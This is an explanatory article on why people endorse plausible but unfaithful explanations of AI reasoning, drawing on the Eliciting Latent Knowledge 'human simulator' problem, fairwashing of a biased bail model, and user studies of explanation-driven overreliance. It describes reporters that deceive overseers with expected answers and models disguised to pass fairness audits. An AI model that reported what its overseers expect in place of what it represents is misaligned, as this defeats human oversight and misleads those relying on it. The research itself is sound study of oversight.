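# Human endorsement of plausible but unfaithful explanations of AI reasoning

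## Why human endorsement is proposed as a test of a correct translation

An AI system's answer often comes with an explanation, written by the same system or a separate program. Some explanations convince readers without describing how the system actually reached the answer. Human endorsement is a person's judgment that an answer or explanation is right, shown by accepting the answer, rating the explanation highly or agreeing to rely on the system. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning models understandable, run experiments on when people endorse such explanations and how often they are wrong to do so.

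The same question matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A trained model stores what it has learned about the world in large arrays of numbers, which may not correspond to human concepts. To use that information, people need a translation of it and a way to tell whether the translation is correct. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggested in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, that people who studied the model closely might recognize the correct translation when they saw it. They turned to this idea after several more definite proposals had failed, and they were not happy with it.

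### The diamond and the camera

The report's running example is an AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The building is full of sensors and actuators that combine in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, but the owner can watch through a camera. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage to expect if the system takes those actions. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage scores best.

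Footage can look good when the diamond is gone, since some action sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them. A capable enough system might fool any number of sensors, and they think it dangerous in itself for owners to race against their own AI. They look inside the predictor instead. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after being tampered with, its calculations must take the tampering into account. In that sense, the predictor has information about the theft that its footage does not show.

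"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore proposes adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The reporter is trained on questions with known answers, which people can supply for simple situations where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that a reporter that answers these questions correctly will also answer correctly in situations nobody can check.

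### Two reporters with the same training score

To show how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that the probabilities of one variable depend on the value of another. Given the values of the observed variables, the net yields probabilities for the rest. The human net might contain a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have no such variable, and instead have one for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

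An ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or a model represents the world. The two ontologies in this example differ, but translating between them is easy because one can search the points for the diamond and see which value of the human variables covers its location. Let *z* be the predictor's picture of the situation and *f* the functions that turn *z* into values of the human variables. A reporter that answers questions from *f*(*z*) is a direct translator, meaning that it reports what the model represents about the world.

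Another reporter, the human simulator, does just as well in training. It takes only the actions *a* and the footage *v*, predicts what a person who saw them would conclude, *H*(*a*, *v*), and answers from that. On the training questions, *f*(*z*) and *H*(*a*, *v*) coincide because people picked easy questions. If people mislabel even a few of them, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistakes.

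The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers when the camera footage is misleading. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) compares two cases with identical footage. In the first, the diamond is safe, and both reporters answer "yes" when asked whether it is still on the pedestal. In the second, someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator still answers "yes", but the direct translator answers "no". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under oversight of varying strength, adopts the terms "human simulator" and "direct translator".

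A correct translation maps a model's internal states to human concepts so that the output matches what the model represents as true. A correct translation can still give a false answer. If the predictor represents the diamond as being in the wrong place, a direct translator will report that wrong location.

### From better labels to a borrowed ontology

Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which that method would produce a bad reporter. They reject a proposal over a single such situation, even an unlikely one, because they want a method that keeps working however capable the system becomes.

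The obvious way to improve the labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator considers a few and exploits one, while an observer checks a few others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would get the question wrong and be penalized in training. But a reporter could instead copy a human who checks all hundred. It would match every label the operator can produce, yet still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

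If the gap lies in human knowledge, AI assistants might close it by helping people do science faster. Several schemes aim to provide such help safely, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The report assumes for the sake of argument that these schemes work. Its counterexample is that gradient descent, which adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors, may reach some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than any process of human understanding could. A future version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, might predict how a protein folds long before a model built with the same resources could explain why it folds that way. People with comparable resources would then still lag behind the predictor, and a reporter that simulated these better-informed people would fail wherever they did.

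The last step is for people to adopt the results of gradient descent instead of competing with it. In a speculative technique that Christiano and colleagues call imitative generalization, a search runs over possible changes to the human Bayes net and selects the change that lets people, with AI assistance, predict best. People would then reason with the best net that the search can find within its budget. This net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people could predict footage very well but not know how to use the net to learn about the diamond. The net might also keep these variables but change what they mean, which is worse if nobody notices.

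The report argues that people who have the predictor's neural net can study it directly, which may be much quicker than discovering it would have been. As an analogy, it imagines that aliens run our universe as a simulation and give us the code, the computer and the program that renders it as video. Working out the rules from inside might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could watch the simulation step forward and look for the parts that correspond to tables and other people. Once they found the true correspondence, their understanding might "click into place", perhaps within a few years. If people can reliably recognize the right correspondence, their recognition could supply the training signal for a reporter.

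Christiano and colleagues also want a description of how people would recognize that a correspondence is correct, for any net. They do not expect to have time to run this procedure, but they want to be convinced that a team with enough time could. Without such a description, they consider themselves back where they started, with a net that predicts very well and a naive search that may find a human simulator.

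The Center also looked for structural marks of a bad reporter, for instance by penalizing complexity, but these alternatives did no better. If the predictor is large enough, a complexity penalty falls more heavily on the direct translator than on the human simulator, because the direct translator grows with the predictor while the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, stays the same size. In early 2022 the Center invited outside proposals and received 197. It answered each of the main families, which made up about 90 percent of the submissions, with a counterexample.

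Footnote 15 admits that the report has "no precise way to specify what these functions should do", meaning the functions written *f* above, and no firm reason to expect them to exist. The report assumes that the predictor's net and the human net each correspond somehow to reality, and that a direct translation runs from the first through reality to the second. It adds, reasonably, that its method does not need a general definition, because it can use constructed cases like the stolen diamond, in which the right answer is plain. But the appeal to recognition was supposed to cover *any* net, including those where the right answer is not plain. For those nets, "true correspondence" has no agreed meaning beyond the expectation that people would recognize it when they saw it.

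### Plausible and faithful

Researchers outside alignment had already encountered the problem of people judging something to be right when it was not. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about models that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized other researchers for confusing plausibility with faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model produced its output. A program that learns to write explanations from human-written examples will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model did. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome for a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.

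Plausibility depends on the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson while a doctor sees the flaw in the reasoning. Faithfulness does not depend on the reader, but it does come in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they ask when one is faithful enough to use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies both the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness and the idea of degrees to written descriptions of a model's internal activations.

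In these terms a human simulator is plausibility perfected. Its answers are, by construction, the ones a human observer would give.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgments of quality have no place in a test of faithfulness, because people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful: "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". This argument doesn't quite rule out people recognizing a correct explanation when they see one, since checking a proposed answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who could never have broken a cipher can see at once that a key is right, because it produces sensible prose and wrong keys produce gibberish. But a human simulator, which is an incorrect translation, produces exactly the prose its reader expects, so it would seem right too.

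Fidelity is a test that seems to avoid human judgment. It measures the share of inputs on which an explanation, used as a predictor, gives the same output as the model. If the explanation is a set of rules, one can run the rules. If it is a text, one can ask people to predict the model's output from the input and the text. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this test to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and they leave open whether that assumption is valid. Relying on it is risky when the set of inputs is limited. The two reporters in the vault example agree on every training question but reach their answers in quite different ways.

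### Evidence of correctness, or the meaning of it

Human endorsement could be what makes a translation correct, as votes make a candidate the winner of an election. It could also be only evidence that the translation is correct, as a jury's verdict is evidence of who committed a crime, even though juries sometimes convict innocent people.

Human endorsement can be treated as evidence that a translation is correct, where its correctness doesn't depend on the endorsement. What the predictor represents depends on the predictor, and people can be mistaken about it. The phrase "click into place" fits this reading, since people can only recognize a correspondence that was already correct. On this reading, the strength of the evidence is an empirical question, and experiments in which people endorse false explanations count directly against relying on endorsement.

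When endorsement is used to define correctness, a translation is correct if, and because, suitable people would endorse it. The definition relies on idealized endorsement, the verdict a person would give under improved conditions, such as having learned the model's ontology and having ample time. Hardly anyone would define correctness by a busy person's first impression. Footnote 15 leaves "correct" undefined, which leaves room for such a definition. The report also discusses the related question of whether a model really "knew" what it failed to report, and says that until someone finds a formal definition "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) comes closer to defining correctness by endorsement, arguing that people could never rationally trust a reporter that humans thinking for arbitrarily long would not prefer. Turning this claim about trust into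 one about correctness takes further argument.

Experiments bear on the definition less directly. If hurried participants endorse a false account, a defender of the definition can reply that they did not meet its conditions. But nobody can observe the verdict people would reach under those ideal conditions. In practice, people would have to estimate it from the verdicts of actual people, which are again evidence with an error rate.

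### What user studies measure

Experiments mainly measure endorsement by whether people accept a particular answer, how highly they rate an explanation of how the model reached it, and whether they are willing to rely on the system.

Accepting a model's answer is a judgment about the world, so someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis is mistaken about the patient. When people rate whether an explanation is true of the model, they are judging the model instead. A reader may reject the diagnosis and still be right to rate the explanation highly, because it describes well how the model went wrong. In many studies, however, people rate something looser, such as whether an explanation is clear or convincing, and those ratings measure only plausibility. People deciding whether to rely on a system are making a judgment about cases they have not seen. Relying on it can be sensible even when it has just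 made a mistake, if it makes fewer mistakes than the person would.

A good result on one measure is therefore weak evidence about the others. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights the words in a text which supposedly determined its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents the model. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

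Two numbers make results comparable across the three measures. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers, or of unfaithful explanations, that people endorse. The likelihood ratio of endorsement is the rate at which people endorse correct items divided by the rate at which they endorse incorrect ones:

likelihood ratio = P(endorse | correct) / P(endorse | incorrect)

In a hypothetical case, reviewers examine 200 proposed translations, 100 of them correct, and endorse 90 of the correct ones and 60 of the incorrect ones. The false acceptance rate is 60 percent, and the likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. An endorsement raises the chance that a translation is correct from 50 percent to 90 in 150, or 60 percent. This gain is small even though the reviewers endorse 90 percent of the correct translations. The odds that a translation is correct after an endorsement are the odds beforehand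 multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If only 20 of the 200 were correct, an endorsement from the same reviewers would raise the chance from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

Now suppose that each translation comes with a persuasive write-up, and the reviewers endorse 96 of the 100 correct ones and 80 of the 100 incorrect ones. They endorse more correct translations than before, so a study that counted only those would report an improvement. But the ratio of the two endorsement rates, which would be 1 if an endorsement carried no information, has dropped to 1.2, and an endorsed translation is now correct about 55 percent of the time.

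The ratio depends on who is judging and which items they judge, and it can fall if someone replaces the incorrect items with more convincing ones. In the extreme case of the hacked camera, an observer who has only the footage sees the same thing whether or not the diamond is there. However careful they are, they will endorse "yes, it is on the pedestal" equally often in both cases, so the ratio is exactly 1. It could be higher for people who can also examine the predictor itself.

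## Law students and a bail model whose explanation hid race and gender

Many studies of explanations use models that nobody fully understands, so nobody can be sure that an explanation is false. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, avoided this problem by using a short, readable list of if-then rules as their "black box". The rules decided whether a defendant was too risky to release on bail. They showed some law students the rules themselves and others an explanation of the rules, and asked them all whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

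### A model designed to be untrustworthy

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The law allows release only if the judge believes the defendant will not flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani had records from several state courts, from 1990 to 2009, on about 32,000 defendants released on bail. Each record contained 37 features, such as age, race, current charge and criminal history, and a label for whether the person had fled or committed a new crime.

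Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of these features a model should use and which it should leave out. The students most wanted to leave out race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail time and missed court dates. It correctly labeled 83 percent of the defendants set aside for testing.

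The model applies different rules to defendants depending on their race. It labels defendants who are not African American risky if they have a prior felony and an active "crime status", and not risky if they have no prior convictions. It labels African American defendants risky if they are men who pay no rent, or if they have neither a live-in partner nor a college education. A 25-year-old man facing a misdemeanor charge might have a low income, no children and no criminal record, and pay no rent. The model would label him risky if he is African American and not risky otherwise.

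Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted MUSE, a program that searches for a short, readable set of rules that reproduces a model's outputs. Their version could exclude some features from the search and favor others. They generated three explanations, all with fidelity above 97 percent. The most flattering one, which mentions neither race nor gender, sorts defendants by the seriousness of the charge and the number of prior arrests, then uses factors such as jail time, missed court dates, home ownership and children.

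### Who would deploy it

Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random, along with its fidelity. They had unlimited time to answer whether, based on this explanation "generated by state-of-the-art ML", they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail time and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
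|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the desired features | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani do not report the size of each group, but 41 people in four groups is about ten per group. The percentages seem to correspond to 1 of 11 students, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between 9.1 and 88 percent. If the two pages were equally persuasive, a gap that large in the same direction would occur less than once in 800 times. The gap between 70 and 88 percent is much weaker evidence. Lakkaraju and Bastani think the desired features probably account for it, but it would disappear if two students had answered differently.

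All the students had read beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal, meaning that the rules matched the model's outputs but did not necessarily describe what produced them. Most of those whose explanations didn't mention race or gender still trusted the model. Every group got the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether it made anyone more careful.

The explanation with all four features was also false, because it included jail time and missed court dates, which the model did not use. Students who read it still reached almost the same verdict as those who read the real rules. Their written reasons suggest this was because they mostly based their decision on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. An inaccurate explanation could therefore lead them to the right decision if it included the features they objected to.

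Nobody asked the students whether the explanation was true, and they could not check. Suppose another model really followed the rules in the most flattering explanation. Students judging that model would see the same page, except with a fidelity of 100 percent instead of 98.2 percent. They would presumably endorse both models at nearly the same rate, so the likelihood ratio of endorsement would be close to 1. The experiment included no trustworthy model, so it measured a false acceptance rate but not this ratio.

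The experiment also needed a standard for calling the model untrustworthy, and Lakkaraju and Bastani used the verdict of the students who saw the model's actual rules. This is a small, practical version of idealized endorsement, and it was possible because the whole model fit on part of a page. No group of people can set that standard for a large neural network by reading its rules.

### Perfect fidelity with the wrong cause

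The misleading explanations worked because features in the data are correlated. A model can use race while an explanation reproduces nearly all of its outputs from other features that vary with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani's Theorem 3.1 shows that the match can even be perfect. Suppose each person has two numerical features, *x*₁, which people want the model to use, and *x*₂, which they want it to leave out. In the data, *x*₁ follows a bell curve centered on zero, and *x*₂ always equals *x*₁. The model and its explanation are:

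model: output 1 if *x*₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

explanation: output 1 if *x*₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0

Both rules output 1 for a person with the values (0.7, 0.7) and 0 for a person with (−1.2, −1.2). Since the two features are equal for everyone, the rules always give the same output, and the explanation has a fidelity of 100 percent. But the model never uses *x*₁, and the explanation leaves out *x*₂.

The rules would disagree about someone with the values (0.7, −1.2), for whom the model outputs 0 and the explanation outputs 1. The data contains no such person, so comparing outputs on real cases cannot show that the explanation is unfaithful. One would have to invent a case where the features differ, or look inside the model.

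Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a version for imperfect correlation. It relies on the fact that disagreements add up at most. If A and B differ on 1 percent of cases, and B and C on 2 percent, then A and C differ on no more than 3 percent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that:

- the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model on 1 percent of cases;
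- the best model that avoids race and gender disagrees with the original model on 2 percent, because it can largely reconstruct them from other features;
- limiting an explanation of this second model to features people accept adds another 1 percent of disagreement.

The unrestricted explanation disagrees with the second model on at most 1 + 2 = 3 percent of cases, so the best explanation of the second model also disagrees with it on at most 3 percent. The best acceptable explanation of the second model disagrees with it on at most 3 + 1 = 4 percent. That same explanation disagrees with the original model on at most 4 + 2 = 6 percent, so some explanation that leaves out race and gender must have a fidelity of at least 94 percent to the original model.

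The most flattering explanation in the bail study had a fidelity of 98.2 percent, so it was wrong about the model for roughly 140 of some 8,000 test defendants. The 25-year-old described above would be one of them if he were African American, since the explanation's rules label him not risky whatever his race. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) suggests looking for low fidelity in particular subgroups, and someone who measured it separately for young Black men might notice a problem. "Fairwashing" means making a model look as though it respects ethical values that it violates. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Fairwashing*, along with a program that searches for fair-looking rule lists that imitate an unfair model. Simply testing such explanations on new people may not help, though, because *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* found that they can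 keep their high fidelity for people whose data wasn't used to build them.

### Inventing cases, asking questions and looking inside

An auditor who can run the bail model on invented cases could change only a defendant's race and see whether the output changes. This would expose the model at once. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that no method limited to inputs and outputs can certify that a model reasons fairly. Their proof sketch imagines a model that behaves fairly on every case the auditor tries and unfairly in actual use. Such a model would have to distinguish the auditor's cases from real ones, or its maker would have to know the auditor's cases in advance. The test therefore can't guarantee fairness, but it could still catch a less carefully disguised model.

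Lakkaraju and Bastani had six of the original 47 students explore the same bail model with MUSE, a tool that could answer questions such as how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six (16.7 percent) trusted the model. This is encouraging, but with so few students, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from below 1 percent to about 64 percent. The students also already suspected the right features, and MUSE could reveal those features. With an unfamiliar model, people may not know what to ask about, and a developer with something to hide could block revealing questions.

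Looking inside the model removes the ambiguity in Theorem 3.1, since anyone who reads the model's rule can see which feature it uses. A neural network's rule is harder to read. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tested every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to output and can run on its own, and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 ways to assign logical operations to its neurons consistent with their activity, which gives more than 45,000 possible explanations in total.

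Most of these accounts were incompatible, although each passed the same tests. Méloux and colleagues also tested candidate algorithms by changing values inside the network and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Two different algorithms passed perfectly. These are toy networks, and the number of accounts fell when a network had to learn several functions at once. Large models may have fewer competing explanations, but finding one that matches perfectly doesn't show that they do.

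An explanation can work differently from the model it explains and still help people understand that model. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares simplified explanations to scientific models such as the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. The law is useful because, under the right conditions, their interactions barely affect pressure or volume. A competent reader takes such an omission to mean that what was left out makes no important difference. By that standard, the flattering bail explanation fails despite its 98.2 percent fidelity, because it leaves out race, which affects the model's output.

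### Accurate explanations of unfair models

Correlated features can also hide a bias when the explanation is accurate. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 participants to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. One model used gender directly, while another used the applicant's university and penalized graduates of women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of each feature's contribution to the prediction, calculated from the model's actual weights.

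The charts helped participants notice unfairness when they showed gender, but not when the bias came through the university. One participant who saw a chart wrote of a women's college graduate that "the applicant didn't go to a good college". With either model, participants who saw charts approved fewer women than those who saw only predictions, even when the charts had helped them notice the bias. Accurate charts alone thus did not prevent unfair decisions. To recognize the bias in the university feature, participants also needed to know that a university could indicate gender. They noticed more unfairness after the researchers told them about the bias and which colleges were associated with women.

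A later experiment used true information that was mostly irrelevant. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model to predict who will pass the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practice. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. On records of about 20,000 candidates, it was right 93.7 percent of the time, while predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8 percent of the time.

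Correll and colleagues randomly assigned 83 online participants to three groups and asked each participant to predict the exam results of eight candidates. All of them saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. The second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw those statistics, charts comparing the candidate with others, and profiles of three similar candidates. These profiles gave the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

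Participants who saw the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other groups. They also agreed with more of its errors, 89.3 percent compared with 75.3 percent. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those given the least information. Because every group saw the same model, the additional material made participants more likely to agree with it without giving them a better reason to do so.

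The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker. The group with the least information rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 out of 7 on average, while the other two groups each averaged 4.8. Differences in ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and ethics could easily have been due to chance. In written answers, 12 of the 28 participants with the least information raised a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either other group. Working out the rule from eight candidates would have been hard in any case. Three participants, one from each group, partly identified what the model relied on, and nobody identified it completely.

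## Experiments in which explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong advice

The bail experiment used one untrustworthy model, so it could not show whether explanations also help people recognize good advice. Researchers can test this by having an AI give advice on many cases with known answers, then counting how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

By 2021, several studies had reported that people decided more accurately when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tabulated eight recent examples in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and noticed that in all eight, the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping.

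### Why higher accuracy did not show better judgment

In one of those studies, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. On their own they were right 51.1 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. With the AI's help they were right 74.6 percent of the time, but the AI alone was right 87.0 percent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Anything that made people accept more of the advice would therefore tend to raise their scores, even if it didn't help them tell which recommendations were wrong.

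*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports another of the eight, on a nutrition task. Explanations raised the share of correct answers from 68 to 74 percent. The AI's own accuracy was 75 percent, so the gain may only reflect participants deferring to it more.

People who accept all of an AI's advice are exactly as accurate as the AI, so complete deference would help those who do worse than the AI even with its help, and hurt those who do better. Bansal and colleagues therefore wanted tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes and blind acceptance would not be the best strategy.

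### Beer reviews, book reviews and law school questions

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and ended up with about 100 per condition. In two of the three tasks, participants read 50 reviews, of beers or of books, and decided whether each was mostly positive or mostly negative. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right 84 percent of the time. In pilot studies, people without help had scored 87 percent on the beer reviews and 85 percent on the book reviews. The third task had 20 multiple-choice logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI got 65 percent of these right, and people without help got 67 percent.

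Some participants worked alone. The others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words. One version highlighted only words that favored the recommended answer, and another also highlighted words that favored the opposite answer. An "adaptive" version showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. The words were usually chosen by LIME, a program that estimates how much each word influenced a model's output. In one condition, a member of the research team picked convincing phrases instead.

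No program could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions at the time, so a researcher wrote them, in at most two sentences each. The preparation book explained only the correct answers, so the researcher made up arguments for the wrong options in the same tone. None of the explanations were based on how the AI had chosen its answer, so they were unfaithful even when the answer was right.

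Participants had good reason to think for themselves. In the review tasks, they learned after each answer whether they were right, and they earned a bonus for scoring above 90 percent. They couldn't reach that score by copying the AI, which scored 84 percent.

The AI's advice helped. On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82 percent in the main study, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89 percent, which was also better than the AI alone. Those who also saw highlights for the recommended answer scored 88 percent. No explanation significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence in any of the three tasks.

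This average combines opposite changes on the beer reviews and LSAT questions, where explaining only the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The beer task had only two possible answers, so these changes mean that people accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw the one-sided highlights did about 5 percent better than people who saw only the AI's confidence.

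Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to notice, because most people got those reviews right on their own. After catching a few, participants may have stopped relying on the AI. In a sample of written answers, 30 percent of book-review participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23 percent for beer reviews and 11 percent for LSAT questions. The paper plots accuracy separately for right and wrong advice but reports no significance test of the difference. Its summary, that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness", therefore somewhat overstates the evidence.

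Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. In the sample, 17 people, about 5 percent of those who had seen explanations, described doing so. Some used the highlights to read faster. On the beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw the adaptive highlights chosen by a researcher found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence, but the group that saw the highlights did not make significantly more accurate decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the participants with an ideally rational decision-maker and concludes that they achieved only a small part of the improvement the AI's advice made possible.

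### A lower bar or a blurred distinction

Explanations might lead people to accept more wrong advice by making them readier to accept any advice, or by making it harder for them to tell right advice from wrong. These problems have different remedies, because learning to be stricter can help people who accept advice too readily but is little use to people who can't tell the difference.

Psychologists use a simple model to separate a greater readiness to accept advice from impaired discrimination, which is a reduced ability to tell right advice from wrong. In this model, a reader forms an impression of how sound a piece of advice seems and accepts it if that impression is above some threshold. Right advice seems sounder on average, but some wrong advice seems sound and some right advice seems doubtful. An explanation that makes all advice seem equally more convincing has the same effect as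 lowering the threshold. An explanation that makes mainly wrong advice seem more convincing impairs discrimination, because impressions of right and wrong advice then overlap more.

In a made-up example, impressions of wrong advice follow a bell curve centered on 0, and impressions of right advice follow one centered on 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A reader whose threshold for accepting advice is 0.5 accepts 69 percent of right advice and 31 percent of wrong advice. If an explanation lowers the threshold to −0.5, the reader accepts 93 percent of right advice and 69 percent of wrong advice. Acceptance rises by 38 percentage points for wrong advice and 24 for right advice, even though the curves are unchanged. So a bigger increase for wrong advice doesn't prove that people have become worse at telling the two apart.

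The lower bar still matters to anyone who treats endorsement as evidence. In this example, the likelihood ratio of endorsement falls from about 2.2 to 1.35, so each endorsement is much weaker evidence that the advice is right. Refusals become stronger evidence that the advice is wrong, because the reader now refuses wrong advice 4.6 times as often as right advice, up from 2.2 times. An overseer who knew that the bar had dropped could pay more attention to refusals, but there would be far fewer of them, and most of the wrong advice would be accepted.

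### What language-model explanations did

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, report the clearest figures on this question. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 real listings, with photographs and technical details, and advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. Three automotive experts had decided the right answers. The researchers selected listings so that the AI was right about exactly 75 percent of them.

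Half the participants also saw written explanations from the model. Separately, half saw the model's assessments based on the photographs alone and the technical details alone, as well as its overall verdict. The researchers made the overall verdict equally accurate whether or not these two assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more.

| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Likelihood ratio |
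|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 69.9% | 60.0% | 1.17 |
| Explanations | 74.6% | 62.3% | 1.20 |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 1.20 |
| Separate assessments as well | 74.7% | 64.2% | 1.16 |

Even without explanations, participants accepted wrong advice almost as often as right advice. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice by 4.7 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. They also lowered the rate at which participants overrode wrong advice from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, but this change could be due to chance. The two effects did not differ significantly from each other, so these results are not good evidence that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

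The data are too imprecise to show whether explanations improved, worsened or did not change people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. One measure of this ability is the odds that people accept right advice divided by the odds that they accept wrong advice. This ratio was about 1.55 without explanations and 1.78 with them, an increase of 15 percent. Given the standard error, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 17 percent to a rise of about 59 percent.

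The separate assessments are a better example of a lower threshold for accepting advice. They significantly increased acceptance of both right advice (by 4.9 points) and wrong advice (by 6.1 points). Measured by odds, participants' ability to distinguish right from wrong advice hardly changed. The effect came from listings where the two assessments agreed. Participants apparently took the agreement as confirmation, although it was not evidence of whether the verdict was right.

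Mishra and colleagues also found that explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points, an ambiguous improvement like the one Bansal and colleagues had found earlier. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, and participants in the most accurate condition were right only 66.9 percent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all of its advice. If the AI had been right half the time and people had still accepted right and wrong advice at the rates observed, explanations would have raised accuracy by only about 1 point. If it had been right less than about a third of the time, explanations would have lowered accuracy.

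Another large experiment found that explanations increased people's reliance on AI predictions without detectably improving their accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether a person's income exceeded a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. All participants saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Three groups in each task also saw explanations that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the predictions. The extremely persuasive ones seemed to have a smaller effect, perhaps because readers found them overdone.

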